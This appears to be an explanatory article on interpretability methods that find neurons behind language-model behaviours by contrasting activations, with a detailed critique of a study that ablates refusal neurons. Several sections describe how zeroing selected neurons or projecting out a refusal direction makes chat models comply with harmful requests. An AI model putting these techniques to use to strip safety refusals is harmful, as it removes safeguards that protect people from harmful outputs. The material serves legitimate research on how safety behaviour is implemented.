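# Finding the few neurons behind a language model's behaviour by contrasting activations

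## Neurons, behaviours and the claim that a few neurons carry a behaviour

A language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. For every token, it computes hundreds of thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations. Interpretability researchers try to relate these numbers to what the model does. Some claim that a behaviour, such as refusing a request, depends on a small set of neurons, and that researchers can find these neurons by comparing activations when the behaviour occurs with activations when it does not.

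Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, claim that a few neurons carry refusal. They picked the 0.1% of neurons whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless requests, and set them to zero while the model ran. Refusals of harmful requests fell by more than half in six of the eight instruct models (models trained further after pretraining to follow instructions and refuse some of them) that they tried. Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, has 458,752 such neurons, so 0.1% is about 460. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, report that a point of grammar, the choice between "is" and "are" after "there", depends on just nine neurons in the same model.

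If such claims hold, people could inspect or edit a behaviour by reading or changing a few hundred numbers, and could switch off a safety behaviour the same way. Most of the evidence so far is about refusal and grammar in open-weight models with 1 to 72 billion parameters.

### What a neuron adds to the computation

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. At each token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. It starts out as a representation of the token itself, and every layer adds to it twice. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the stream after layer i is

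r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾

where a⁽ⁱ⁾ is the output of attention and m⁽ⁱ⁾ the output of the MLP (short for multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information from earlier positions to later ones. The MLP processes each position separately, through a wide hidden layer. After the last layer the model multiplies the stream by one more matrix, which gives a score, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The higher the logit, the more probable the token.

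Arora and colleagues use a benchmark of sentence openings such as "The parents" and "The parent". After the plural, a competent model gives "are" a higher logit than "is", and after the singular it does the reverse. This behaviour is easy to measure as the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". In a longer opening like "The parents near the car", the model has to predict the verb at the position of "car", so attention must first carry the information that the subject is plural from "parents" to "car", which no MLP neuron can do. Refusal is harder to measure than subject-verb agreement because it is a property of a whole answer, and researchers have to classify answers by stock phrases or with a second model.

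Current MLPs are mostly gated. Write x for the residual stream after a rescaling step. The hidden layer and the output are then

h = φ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x,  m = W_down h

where φ is a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Shazeer defined several such layers in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). The variant called SwiGLU has since become standard in open models, among them Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-V2, according to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026). Its φ is the Swish function, which is close to z for large positive z and close to zero for large negative z.

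A neuron is one entry of h, after the nonlinearity and before the multiplication by W_down (the down-projection). For neuron j, with g_j and u_j the matching rows of W_gate and W_up, and d_j the matching column of W_down,

h_j = φ(g_j · x) (u_j · x),  m = Σ_j h_j d_j

At each token, neuron j adds a multiple h_j of its vector d_j to the residual stream. Training fixes d_j, so only h_j changes with the text. If adding d_j raises the logit of "are" relative to "is", a large positive h_j favours the plural verb.

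The multiple can also be negative. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, stress that a gated neuron may add its output vector in one context and subtract it in another. Suppose the gate product g_j · x is 3 and the other product is −2. Swish(3) is about 2.86, so the activation is about −5.7 and the neuron subtracts its vector. If the gate product is −3, the activation is only about 0.3 and the neuron adds a small multiple of its vector. The same neuron can therefore favour "are" after one opening and "is" after another, so calling it "active" doesn't specify the direction of its effect.

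### Why single neurons might be meaningful units, and why they might not

We can describe an activation vector along any set of axes, so we need a reason to single out the neurons. The usual reason comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). If we apply any invertible transformation to a word embedding and undo it in the weights that follow, we get an identical model with different coordinates. The individual coordinates of an embedding, or of the residual stream, therefore have no special standing. The same isn't true in the hidden layer of an MLP, because φ acts on each coordinate separately, so rotating the axes before φ changes the output. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis and reserve the word "neuron" for them. The choice of axes seems to matter in practice. For subject–verb agreement, Arora and colleagues needed about a hundred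 times fewer units when they used entries of h instead of entries of the MLP's output.

A privileged basis encourages a network to align meaningful properties with individual neurons, but doesn't guarantee it. The main reason to doubt that they align is superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features (loosely, properties of the input that a network represents) in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones on separate axes and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. These directions overlap, so when one feature is present, its neighbours also appear weakly present. The overlap does little harm when features are rare, because two of them seldom occur together.

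High-dimensional spaces have room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than they have dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes a setting with far fewer features active at once than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features. A neuron then cannot belong to one feature alone, so it will be polysemantic, meaning that it activates for several unrelated things.

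Real models seem to contain both kinds of neuron. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers that could use only a handful of neurons, on seven models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In early layers they found neurons that each activate on many unrelated phrases, so it takes a combination of several to identify a compound such as "social security". In middle layers they found neurons that seemed dedicated to one broad property of the text, such as being Python code. They add that no available method can settle whether such a neuron has only one meaning. The textbook-style *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests that rare features are the natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions. If this conjecture is right, agreement or refusal neurons might be easier to find.

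Many researchers have responded to superposition by learning new units to use in place of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, where each entry is called a feature. A transcoder is similar, but it learns to reproduce the MLP's output from its input. Both need extra training and reproduce the original only approximately. Gradient-based tests can test whether they give smaller circuits than plain neurons.

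Neurons and transcoder features overlap. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 public transcoders and found that about half of the active features in late layers had weights closely matching those of a single neuron. In early layers of the models they traced layer by layer, the share was close to zero. The texts that activated a neuron most strongly were about as coherent as those for a transcoder feature, but over the full range of activations the neurons' texts were clearly less coherent. Neurons also failed to capture narrow concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski checked whether the text that most activated the best-matching unit contained the phrase. It did for 75.6% of the learned features and almost none of the neurons.

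The search for behaviour neurons looks promising in late layers and for broad properties. But an average over many prompts includes a neuron's weak activations, whose meaning is least clear. A neuron that is more active on "The parents" than on "The parent" may have other functions in other texts, and setting it to zero removes those as well.

### From contrasts on whole layers to contrasts on neurons

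Researchers compared activations on paired prompts in the residual stream before they did so in neurons. They mainly used the difference-in-means vector. To compute it for "is" and "are", one would run many plural openings and many singular ones, record the residual stream at the last token in some layer, average each group, and subtract one average from the other. The result should point in the direction that separates plural from singular, provided the two groups differ in nothing else.

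Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, turned this into a way of controlling a model. (Later papers usually cite the work as Rimsky et al. 2024.) Their contrast set, the two groups of inputs, consisted of multiple-choice questions that appear once with the answer showing a behaviour and once with the opposite answer. The two versions differ only in the final letter, A or B. They averaged the difference in the residual stream at that letter:

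v = (1/|D|) Σ [ a_L(p, c⁺) − a_L(p, c⁻) ]

Here D is the set of questions, a_L the stream at layer L, p the question, and c⁺ and c⁻ the two answers. While the model wrote its reply, they added a multiple of v to the stream at every position after the prompt. In multiple-choice tests on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat, this raised or lowered all seven behaviours they tried, including refusal and flattery of the user's opinions. Large multiples made the text worse. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out another weakness, that the method adds the same amount however much of the behaviour is already present.

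Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied the idea to refusal in 13 chat models. They took 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and computed a difference-in-means vector for every layer and for each token position between the end of the instruction and the start of the answer. From these candidates they kept the one that worked best on separate validation prompts. Then they made two changes to the running model. Removing the component along the unit vector r̂ from the stream everywhere,

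x′ = x − r̂ r̂ᵀ x

made the models comply with harmful requests. Adding the vector at its own layer made them refuse harmless ones, such as a question about the health benefits of yoga. Later work has complicated the picture of one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes separate vectors for 11 kinds of refusal and finds that they point in clearly different directions, although steering with any of them has much the same effect.

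A difference-in-means vector says little about where in the network the difference arises. Because the residual stream is a sum, though, one can take the vector apart. At a given position,

μ⁺ − μ⁻ = Δe + Σ_i Δa⁽ⁱ⁾ + Σ_i Σ_j δ_j⁽ⁱ⁾ d_j⁽ⁱ⁾

where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the two group means, Δe is the difference in the token embeddings, Δa⁽ⁱ⁾ the difference in mean attention output at layer i, and δ_j⁽ⁱ⁾ the difference between neuron j's mean activations on the two groups. This last quantity is the neuron's contrast score. The sums run over all layers up to the one where the vector was measured. Neuron-level work asks which of the many terms in the double sum matter.

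Herring and colleagues write that the refusal direction decomposes into fewer than 0.1% of MLP neurons, which, taken literally, would mean that those neurons' terms in the decomposition make up most of the vector. They evaluate the neurons by steering and by benchmark scores, neither of which measures how much of the vector the neurons supply. A set of neurons could change refusals a great deal while supplying only a modest part of the vector, or could supply most of it with little effect if later layers don't use it.

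### Ablation, patching and steering

Researchers test whether neurons matter for a behaviour by changing the neurons' activations during a run and watching the output. Ablation replaces an activation with zero or with its average over some dataset. Zero ablation of Shilov and colleagues' nine neurons changed the model's continuation of "Ten cards are put into five envelopes so that there" from "are" (probability almost 1) to "is" (probability 0.65).

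Patching replaces a neuron's activation with the one the same neuron had in another run or another model. For example, one can run "The parent", save the activations of the chosen neurons, then run "The parents" with the saved values in place and check how far the logit difference moves towards "is". In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) generally prefer patching to ablation because the two prompts differ only in the property of interest. Ablation disturbs everything the neuron contributes, including information the prompts share, such as that the text is English and that a verb comes next. However, patching only finds neurons that are sensitive to the chosen difference.

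Steering changes activations to change the model's behaviour. Contrastive activation addition does this by adding a vector. To steer with neurons, researchers usually multiply each chosen activation by a constant, where 0 is zero ablation, 1 leaves the model unchanged, and 2 doubles the neuron's contribution. The value used to replace an activation can affect the result considerably.

### Five claims about a set of neurons

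A paper's claim to have found "the neurons for" a behaviour may mean any of five things. Each needs different evidence, and most do not follow from one another.

The weakest claim is that the neurons' mean activation differs between "The parents" and "The parent". This would be true even of a neuron that only responds to the final letter "s".

A study may also claim that the neurons predict the behaviour, so that someone who sees only their activations on new prompts can tell whether the model will write "are" or "is". Successful prediction rules out differences that were accidents of the original prompts, but it does not show that the model uses the neurons to choose the verb. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, explain this distinction using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, in which observation supports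 claims of association and only intervention supports claims about effects. In their example, activations in a layer predict refusal. This shows that refusal can be decoded from that layer, but not that the layer computes it, because an earlier layer could represent some other property that causes both the activations and the refusal.

A set of neurons is necessary for a behaviour, such as preferring "are" after "The parents", if ablating the set removes or weakens that behaviour. Showing that the whole set is necessary reveals little about its individual members. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of two components that each do the same job, where either one is enough, so disabling only one has no visible effect. Shilov and colleagues found something similar in a set of six neurons that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". Removing any one of the six did almost no damage,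 but removing several began to disrupt the predictions.

Sufficiency means that the set alone preserves or produces the behaviour, and researchers test at least three versions of it. Shilov and colleagues keep the set and zero the other MLP neurons in the layers it spans, apart from a few that are influential on a large share of all text. Attention and the remaining layers stay intact, so the set is sufficient only in combination with them. In a patching experiment, sufficiency means that copying the neurons' activations from a run on "The parents" into a run on "The parent" makes the model produce "are". Arditi and colleagues call their refusal direction sufficient because adding it produces refusals. That shows the direction can force the behaviour, but not that nothing else contributes when the model refuses without this intervention. As Heimersheim and Nanda remark, a sufficient set is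 not necessarily the smallest possible one, and it can contain many neurons that play no part in the behaviour.

The last claim, specificity, is that random sets of the same number of neurons do not have the same effect. Without this comparison, a drop in the preference for "are" might only show that ablating that many neurons disrupts the model, whichever neurons they are. For the "an" neurons, Shilov and colleagues measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when nothing changes. The median divergence was 4.99 when they ablated the six neurons, and 0.053 when they kept only those six and a few generally influential neurons in the MLPs of the layers containing them. When they ablated six random neurons, the divergence was close to zero for most prompts. Together, these results support necessity, sufficiency and specificity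 for one narrow behaviour. However, results of this kind hold for the prompts and interventions that the researchers used. In the refusal example of Joshi and colleagues, a successful intervention does not justify calling the neurons "the" refusal mechanism or expecting the effect to carry over to new kinds of attack.

### Neuron sets and circuits

All five claims are about a set of neurons and leave open how those neurons work together. A circuit in the strict sense also includes the connections. Arora and colleagues define it as a sparse subgraph of the model's computation, with units as nodes and causal influences between them as edges. For "The parents are", a circuit might consist of an early neuron that marks the plural at "parents" and a later neuron that takes this mark as input and raises the logit of "are". The neuron set would include both neurons but not the connection between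 them.

Many papers call their list of neurons a "circuit". Herring and colleagues use the word for their top 0.1%, which they obtain by ranking neurons one at a time, without measuring how neurons influence one another. Below, "neuron set" means such a list, even where a paper calls it a "circuit", and "circuit" refers only to work that also traces the connections between neurons.

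## Comparing activations on two sets of prompts

The most direct way to look for the neurons behind a behaviour is to run two groups of prompts through a model and keep the neurons whose average activation differs most between the groups. Herring and colleagues call their version contrastive neuron attribution. It needs only ordinary runs of the model, without gradients or extra training. The word "attribution" is loose, because the method measures how much a neuron's activation differs, not how much the neuron changes the output.

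### Contrastive neuron attribution step by step

The method starts from a positive set of prompts P⁺ that have some property and a negative set P⁻ that lack it. For refusal, P⁺ contains harmful requests, and P⁻ contains harmless ones with similar wording, such as how to bake a cake or change a tyre. For every prompt x, Herring and colleagues record the activation h_j⁽ⁱ⁾(x) of each neuron j in each layer i. They read it at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the first token of its answer. The contrast score is the difference between the two averages:

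δ_j⁽ⁱ⁾ = (1/|P⁺|) Σ_{x∈P⁺} h_j⁽ⁱ⁾(x) − (1/|P⁻|) Σ_{x∈P⁻} h_j⁽ⁱ⁾(x)

They rank the neurons from all layers together by the absolute value of the score and keep the top 0.1%. Since the sign doesn't matter, the set can include neurons that are more active on harmless requests. They use 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts for their main refusal test, and only eight of each for their other experiments.

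Some neurons are very active on almost any text. To exclude them, Herring and colleagues run a varied collection of prompts and note which neurons are among the 0.1% most active on each one. They remove from the set any neuron that is in this group on at least 80% of the prompts. In *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) listed the 500 most active neurons in each layer for 14 exam subjects and found that even unrelated subjects shared many of them. Subtracting the average over P⁻ should already cancel most of this shared activity, so the filter is a second safeguard. It is lenient, since a neuron that ranks in the top 0.1% on 70% of the prompts still passes.

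In *RACE*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) filter neurons by the selection score itself. They score every neuron on both a target domain, such as writing code, and reference data, then exclude those that rank near the top on the reference data. This removes generally useful neurons even if their activations are modest.

### Raw and standardised differences

A raw difference favours neurons with large activations. Take two invented neurons:

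| | Mean, harmful | Mean, harmless | Standard deviation | Raw difference | Difference ÷ standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 12 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Neuron B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 |

Neuron A ranks higher by raw difference, but its activation is a poor predictor of whether a prompt is harmful. If the activations are normally distributed with these values, guessing "harmful" whenever the activation is above the midpoint of the two means is right 57% of the time for neuron A and 98% of the time for neuron B.

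A noisy neuron can also outrank others by chance. With eight prompts per group, the standard error of neuron A's difference is 6 × √(2/8) = 3, which is larger than the difference. A neuron with the same spread and no real difference would show a gap of more than 0.8, and so outrank neuron B, in about four samples out of five. With 100 prompts per group, this would still happen in about one sample out of three. If a model has many neurons with activations on neuron A's scale, a large share of the top 0.1% could be there by chance.

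The usual remedy is to divide by the standard deviation s, pooled over the two groups, which gives Cohen's d:

d = (μ⁺ − μ⁻) / s

*Atomic Literary Styling* (2025) ranks neurons this way to separate original prose from AI-written text. It adds a significance test with a threshold of about one in a hundred million. The threshold has to be that strict because the study tests 98,304 neurons, and about 4,900 would pass by chance at the conventional 5% level. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) instead keeps only neurons whose activations overlap little between languages. On such a measure, neuron A's two bell curves would share about 87% of their area and neuron B's about 5%.

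*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) uses Cohen's d to help find safety neurons because a neuron that responds extremely strongly to a single harmful prompt can have a large mean difference. However, the final set contains every neuron that either has a d above 1 or qualifies by the size of its mean difference, so a neuron with one extreme response can still be selected.

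Standardising also introduces a bias, because Cohen's d measures how well a neuron separates the two groups, regardless of how much it contributes to the residual stream. A neuron with means of 0.009 and 0.001 and a standard deviation of 0.001 has d = 8, twice that of neuron B, although it may contribute almost nothing.

The raw difference doesn't measure the contribution either. In a gated MLP, h_j = φ(g_j · x)(u_j · x), and the neuron adds h_j d_j to the residual stream. If we multiply u_j by ten and divide d_j by ten, the model computes the same function, but the neuron's raw difference δ_j is ten times as large. So the raw ranking depends partly on how training happened to divide a neuron's strength between its input and output weights. Cohen's d doesn't change under this rescaling, and neither does the product of δ_j and the length of d_j.

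Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, use that product. They looked for a neuron in Qwen3.5-4B that makes a fictional texting partner sound guarded or eager. Their score is

q_j = (‖d_j‖ / m) δ_j

where ‖d_j‖ is the length of the neuron's output vector and m the median length of the residual stream after that layer. The score expresses the difference in the neuron's contribution as a share of a typical stream vector, which makes layers comparable. It doesn't penalise noise. Wang and colleagues do: they estimate each neuron's average contribution along the direction of its layer's whole output and rank neurons by a lower bound on that average, so a few extreme prompts cannot carry a neuron to the top.

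The handling of signs also affects the score. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) computes a standardised difference on the hidden layer of gated MLPs, but takes absolute values before averaging. A neuron with an activation of 5 on one set of prompts and −5 on the other would therefore score zero, even though it pushes the residual stream in opposite directions on the two sets.

### Why the selected neurons lie in late layers

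Ranking neurons from all layers together assumes that a difference of 1 means the same in every layer. Researchers met this problem in image networks long before they looked for refusal neurons. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016) compared several ways of scoring units for removal. Without rescaling, scores based on activations favoured the middle layers, while scores based on weights favoured the first ones. *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* (2022) explains that later weights can shrink or enlarge any unit's activation, so a peak of 1 in one unit may matter as much as a peak of 10 in another.

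Herring and colleagues rank raw differences, and their neurons come overwhelmingly from late layers. They located the 200 highest-scoring neurons for refusal, for recall of capital cities and for subject–verb agreement in two small instruct models:

| Task | Llama-3.2-1B, last 3 of 16 layers | Qwen2.5-3B, last 3 of 36 layers | Qwen2.5-3B, last 9 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 87.0% | 58.0% | 95.0% |
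| Capitals | 86.5% | 68.5% | 100.0% |
| Verb agreement | 82.5% | 57.5% | 97.0% |
| An even spread would give | 19% | 8% | 25% |

They interpret this as a general fact about where models distinguish between kinds of content. The figures are nearly identical for three unrelated tasks and for the base models, which seldom refuse. This at least rules out treating the late position as a sign of refusal.

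Differences in activation size between layers could produce the same pattern. If activations are larger in late layers, differences between averages will tend to be larger there too, and a single ranking across all layers will favour late neurons. *Mitigating Quantization Errors Due to Activation Spikes in GLU-Based LLMs* (2024) found unusually large hidden activations in both the early and the late layers of gated MLPs. That might help explain why there are many late neurons, but not why there are few early ones. Wang and colleagues select the same number of neurons in every layer, so they don't need to compare scores between layers.

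Another possible explanation is unrelated to scale. At the last prompt token, the late layers are about to determine the next token, which should differ between the two groups of prompts: "is" or "are" in one task, the start of an apology or the start of an answer in another. Contrasting activations at that position may find the neurons that produce this token, even if the decision happened earlier.

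Contrasts on other behaviours have led to earlier layers. Chawla and Dhiman used their rescaled score to choose their final neuron, which is in layer 9 of 32, but they averaged over the tokens of whole replies instead of reading the last prompt token. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) studies sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user whatever the facts. It used activation differences and the accuracy of simple classifiers to select nine layers of Gemma-2-2B between layer 5 and layer 24. Because both studies differ from Herring and colleagues' in behaviour, model and method, they show only that a contrast doesn't always lead to the last layers. Ranking the neurons for the same three tasks by standardised or rescaled differences could separate the explanations. Herring and colleagues report no such ranking, so scale remains a plausible but unconfirmed cause for their sets.

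Even taken at face value, the layer data do not support the paper's conclusion that steering refusal requires intervening only in roughly the last 10% of layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, 42% of the top refusal neurons lie before the last three layers. Nous Research's *Model Neuroscience*, a web article that accompanies the paper, plots 200 top-ranked neurons for the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These come from 15 layers between layer 11 and layer 31, the model's last. The ablation also covered the whole selected set and did not test the late-layer neurons separately.

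### What a contrast between harmful and harmless prompts isolates

A well-scaled score still reflects everything that differs between the two groups. Harmful requests differ from harmless ones in subject, vocabulary and harmfulness, and also because the model refuses them. A neuron that detects harm and a neuron that starts a refusal will therefore both have high contrast scores.

Separating harmfulness from refusal takes four groups of prompts:

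| | The model refuses | The model answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request** | The usual positive set | Requests that get past the model's training |
| **Harmless request** | Requests refused by mistake, often because of an alarming word | The usual negative set |

Let m_HR be a neuron's mean activation on harmful requests that the model refuses, m_HA on harmful requests that it answers, and m_BR and m_BA the same for benign requests. The effect of refusal, averaged over both kinds of request, and the effect of harmfulness, averaged over both outcomes, are

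E_refusal = ½ [(m_HR − m_HA) + (m_BR − m_BA)]

E_harm = ½ [(m_HR − m_BR) + (m_HA − m_BA)]

E_harm and E_refusal add up to m_HR − m_BA, which is what the usual contrast measures when the model refuses every harmful request and answers every harmless one. Ranking neurons by this sum therefore cannot separate the two effects. Suppose one neuron has a mean activation of 5 on all harmful requests and 1 on all harmless ones, and another has a mean of 5 whenever the model refuses and 1 whenever it answers. Both have a contrast score of 4. In the four-cell design, the first has E_harm = 4 and E_refusal = 0, and the second has E_harm = 0 and E_refusal = 4.

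Models seem to represent the two properties separately. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected prompts for all four cells and ran them through three chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They read the residual stream at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the chat template, the fixed markers that surround the request and precede the answer. In each layer, they computed one average vector for refused harmful requests and another for answered harmless ones. Then they checked which average the prompts from the two unusual cells resembled more.

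At the end of the request, the vectors grouped by harmfulness, and harmful requests that the model went on to answer mostly resembled the harmful ones it refused. At the end of the template, the vectors grouped by what the model was about to do. Harmful requests that it answered resembled the harmless ones it answered, and harmless requests that it refused resembled the harmful ones it refused. Removing the template's markers after the request also changed the model's behaviour, reducing Llama-3-8B's refusals of harmful requests from 96.0% to 58.9%.

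Zhao and colleagues then computed a difference-in-means vector for harmfulness at the end of the request and one for refusal at the end of the template. In Llama 2, the two were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. Adding either vector could make a model refuse harmless requests, so to tell their effects apart, the researchers appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered with "Certainly" or "No". If a vector made the model represent the request as harmful, the answer should be "Certainly", but if it only made the model more likely to refuse, the answer should be "No". On harmless requests, adding the harmfulness vector changed the models' answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal vector generally left them at "No".

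When searching for neurons, the choice of token at which to read activations therefore helps define the behaviour. Herring and colleagues read the last token of the prompt but don't specify whether it belongs to the request or to the template. If the findings of Zhao and colleagues carry over to neurons, reading at the end of the template would favour refusal neurons, and reading at the end of the request would favour neurons that respond to harm. But they studied whole residual stream vectors, so it is still unknown which neurons contribute to the refusal and harm signals. It is also hard to find typical prompts for the unusual cells, which hold harmless requests that models refuse and harmful ones that they answer. The harmless requests tend to contain alarming words, and the harmful ones are often disguised or mild, so wording can still differ between cells.

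A badly matched contrast can select the wrong neurons for harmless behaviours too. Chawla and Dhiman first compared a character's guarded replies with those of an ordinary AI assistant. This selected neurons that either did little or made the character sound like a help desk, presumably because the two groups differed in who was speaking as well as in warmth. They then wrote a guarded reply and an eager reply to each of eight messages, both in the character's voice and of similar length. Comparing these replies led them to a neuron that shifted the character between coldness and warmth.

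Even with well-matched prompts, comparing only MLP neurons misses whatever attention contributes. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) measured how much each component adds along the refusal direction in four models. In all four, the largest individual contributions came from attention, and the MLPs made smaller contributions spread over many layers. In one model, two MLPs contributed in the opposite direction. This is hard to reconcile with the claim by Herring and colleagues that the refusal direction decomposes into fewer than 0.1% of the MLP neurons. However, *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026), which edits weights and observes the change in refusals to compare ways of selecting refusal neurons, concludes that refusal is concentrated in the MLPs. The two papers' results are compatible if attention brings most of the signal to the last position and a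 small number of neurons still affect whether the model refuses.

### Ablating the selected neurons

Herring and colleagues set their selected neurons to zero and counted refusals on a public benchmark of 100 harmful requests. Their paper contains two sets of results for the same eight instruct models. The main test uses neurons selected with 100 prompts per group. The comparison with contrastive activation addition uses neurons selected with eight per group. The refusal rates before and after ablation were:

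| Instruct model | Main test | Method comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 90% → 34% | 43.4% → 20.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84% → 47% | 57.6% → 26.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% → 34% | 88.9% → 5.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86% → 18% | 72.7% → 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 93% → 12% | 97.0% → 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90% → 58% | 92.9% → 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87% → 2% | 82.8% → 13.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 78% → 8% | 65.7% → 5.1% |

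In the main test, the average refusal rate falls from 87% to 27%. That is a large effect for one neuron in a thousand, and it appears in every model. However, refusals fell by only 44% in Llama-3.2-3B and 36% in Qwen2.5-3B. These results contradict the introduction, which says that the reduction of over 50% reported in the abstract holds consistently across all the models.

The results for the unmodified models are harder to explain. Without any ablation, Llama-3.2-1B refuses 90% of the requests in the main test but 43.4% in the method comparison. Herring and colleagues attribute the difference to the smaller set of prompts they used to select neurons for the method comparison. But those prompts only determine which neurons to ablate, so they cannot affect a model in which nothing is ablated. Something else must have changed, perhaps the chat template, the sampling method, or the rule for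 counting refusals. The percentages in the method comparison also fit 99 requests rather than 100, since 43 refusals out of 99 is 43.4%.

Until the cause is known, we can't tell from the two columns how the number of selection prompts affects the result. In Llama-3.1-8B, the neurons selected with eight prompts per group left 5.1% of refusals, and those selected with 100 left 34%. There is good reason to think the evaluations also differed in other ways, so this gap may not mean that more data selected a less effective set.

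The results also depend on how refusals are identified. The method comparison uses a keyword classifier, which looks for stock phrases. To check the ablation further, Herring and colleagues had another language model, Llama-3.3-70B, score the answers for harmful compliance from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). The scores rose by an average of 31% for the Qwen models but only 6% for the Llama models, even though the Llama models' refusal rates had fallen by an average of 54 percentage points in the main test. Ablation may often have removed the Llama models' usual refusal phrases without making them do what the user asked. The selected neurons in these models may therefore affect how a refusal is worded more than whether the model refuses.

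The paper reports no ablation of random neurons, so it does not directly test specificity. Ablation did not simply break the models, since their average accuracy on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, stayed within one percentage point of the original. But refusal could be easier to disturb than exam answers, in which case ablating many other sets of neurons might also reduce it. *Faithfulness to Refusal* gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. It also tested units selected by their mean activation alone, with no contrast between harmful and harmless prompts. Most of these units were not specific to refusal, but some supported it, and zeroing the whole set reduced refusals.

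A useful control set would have the same number of neurons in each layer as the selected set, with similar typical activations. If the selected neurons are mostly highly active and in late layers, neurons drawn at random from the whole model will mostly be less active and in earlier layers, so a smaller effect from ablating them would prove little.

Chawla and Dhiman ran a control of this kind for their single neuron. They added a vector of equal length through three random neurons of the same layer, and three language models then rated how distant the character's replies were, from 1 to 5. One rater gave the unmodified model an average of 1.17, the random neurons 1.50 to 1.83, and the chosen neuron 2.92. The chosen neuron clearly had a larger effect, but random neurons produced between a fifth and two fifths of its apparent effect. Herring and colleagues ran no such control, so they cannot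 tell how much of their effect random neurons would also produce.

Setting a neuron to zero is a blunt way to test a contrast because it can remove more than the difference between the two sets of prompts. In the invented example, neuron A's average activation is 12 on harmful prompts and 10 on harmless ones. Zeroing it on a harmful prompt changes it by 12, while replacing it with the harmless average would remove only the difference of 2. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* similarly sets a language's neurons to their average over the other languages, which keeps them within their usual range.

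### The comparison with contrastive activation addition

Herring and colleagues present neuron ablation as a cleaner tool than contrastive activation addition, which adds a difference-in-means vector to the residual stream. They varied the strength α of both methods from 0 to 1 on the eight instruct models. At full strength, neuron ablation kept generation quality above 0.96 out of 1 in every model, while the added vector lowered it to below 0.60 in six of the eight. The vector also reduced average MMLU accuracy to nearly zero.

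The two strength scales don't measure the same thing, however. For a selected neuron, the activation at strength α is

h_j′ = (1 − α) h_j

so the change can never exceed the neuron's own activation. With contrastive activation addition, the change to the stream is α times a vector v. The experimenters decide how long v is and where to add it. Had they used a vector half as long, the same damage would have appeared only at twice the strength. A comparison at α = 1 thus sets the natural end point of one method against an arbitrary point on the other.

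A fair comparison would measure quality at settings where both methods reduce refusals equally. According to the paper, the added vector reduces refusals about as much as neuron ablation at moderate strengths, and quality drops sharply only beyond α = 0.5. The advantage of ablation is therefore clearest at vector strengths that nobody would need to use. Some of it may also come from the fact that ablation can go no further than setting activations to zero. When Herring and colleagues doubled the activations of the selected neurons in Qwen2.5-3B instead of removing them, the model's output degenerated into repetition, and Nous Research lists the loss of quality under amplification as an open problem.

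The quality measure is also limited, because it only detects repetition. It is 1 − r, where r is the share of repeated n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) in an answer, so a fluent answer that is wrong or ignores the question gets full marks. Repetition also inflates the refusal counts. When the vector was added at full strength, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-72B appeared to refuse 100% and 98% of the requests, because the keyword classifier mistook degenerate text for refusals.

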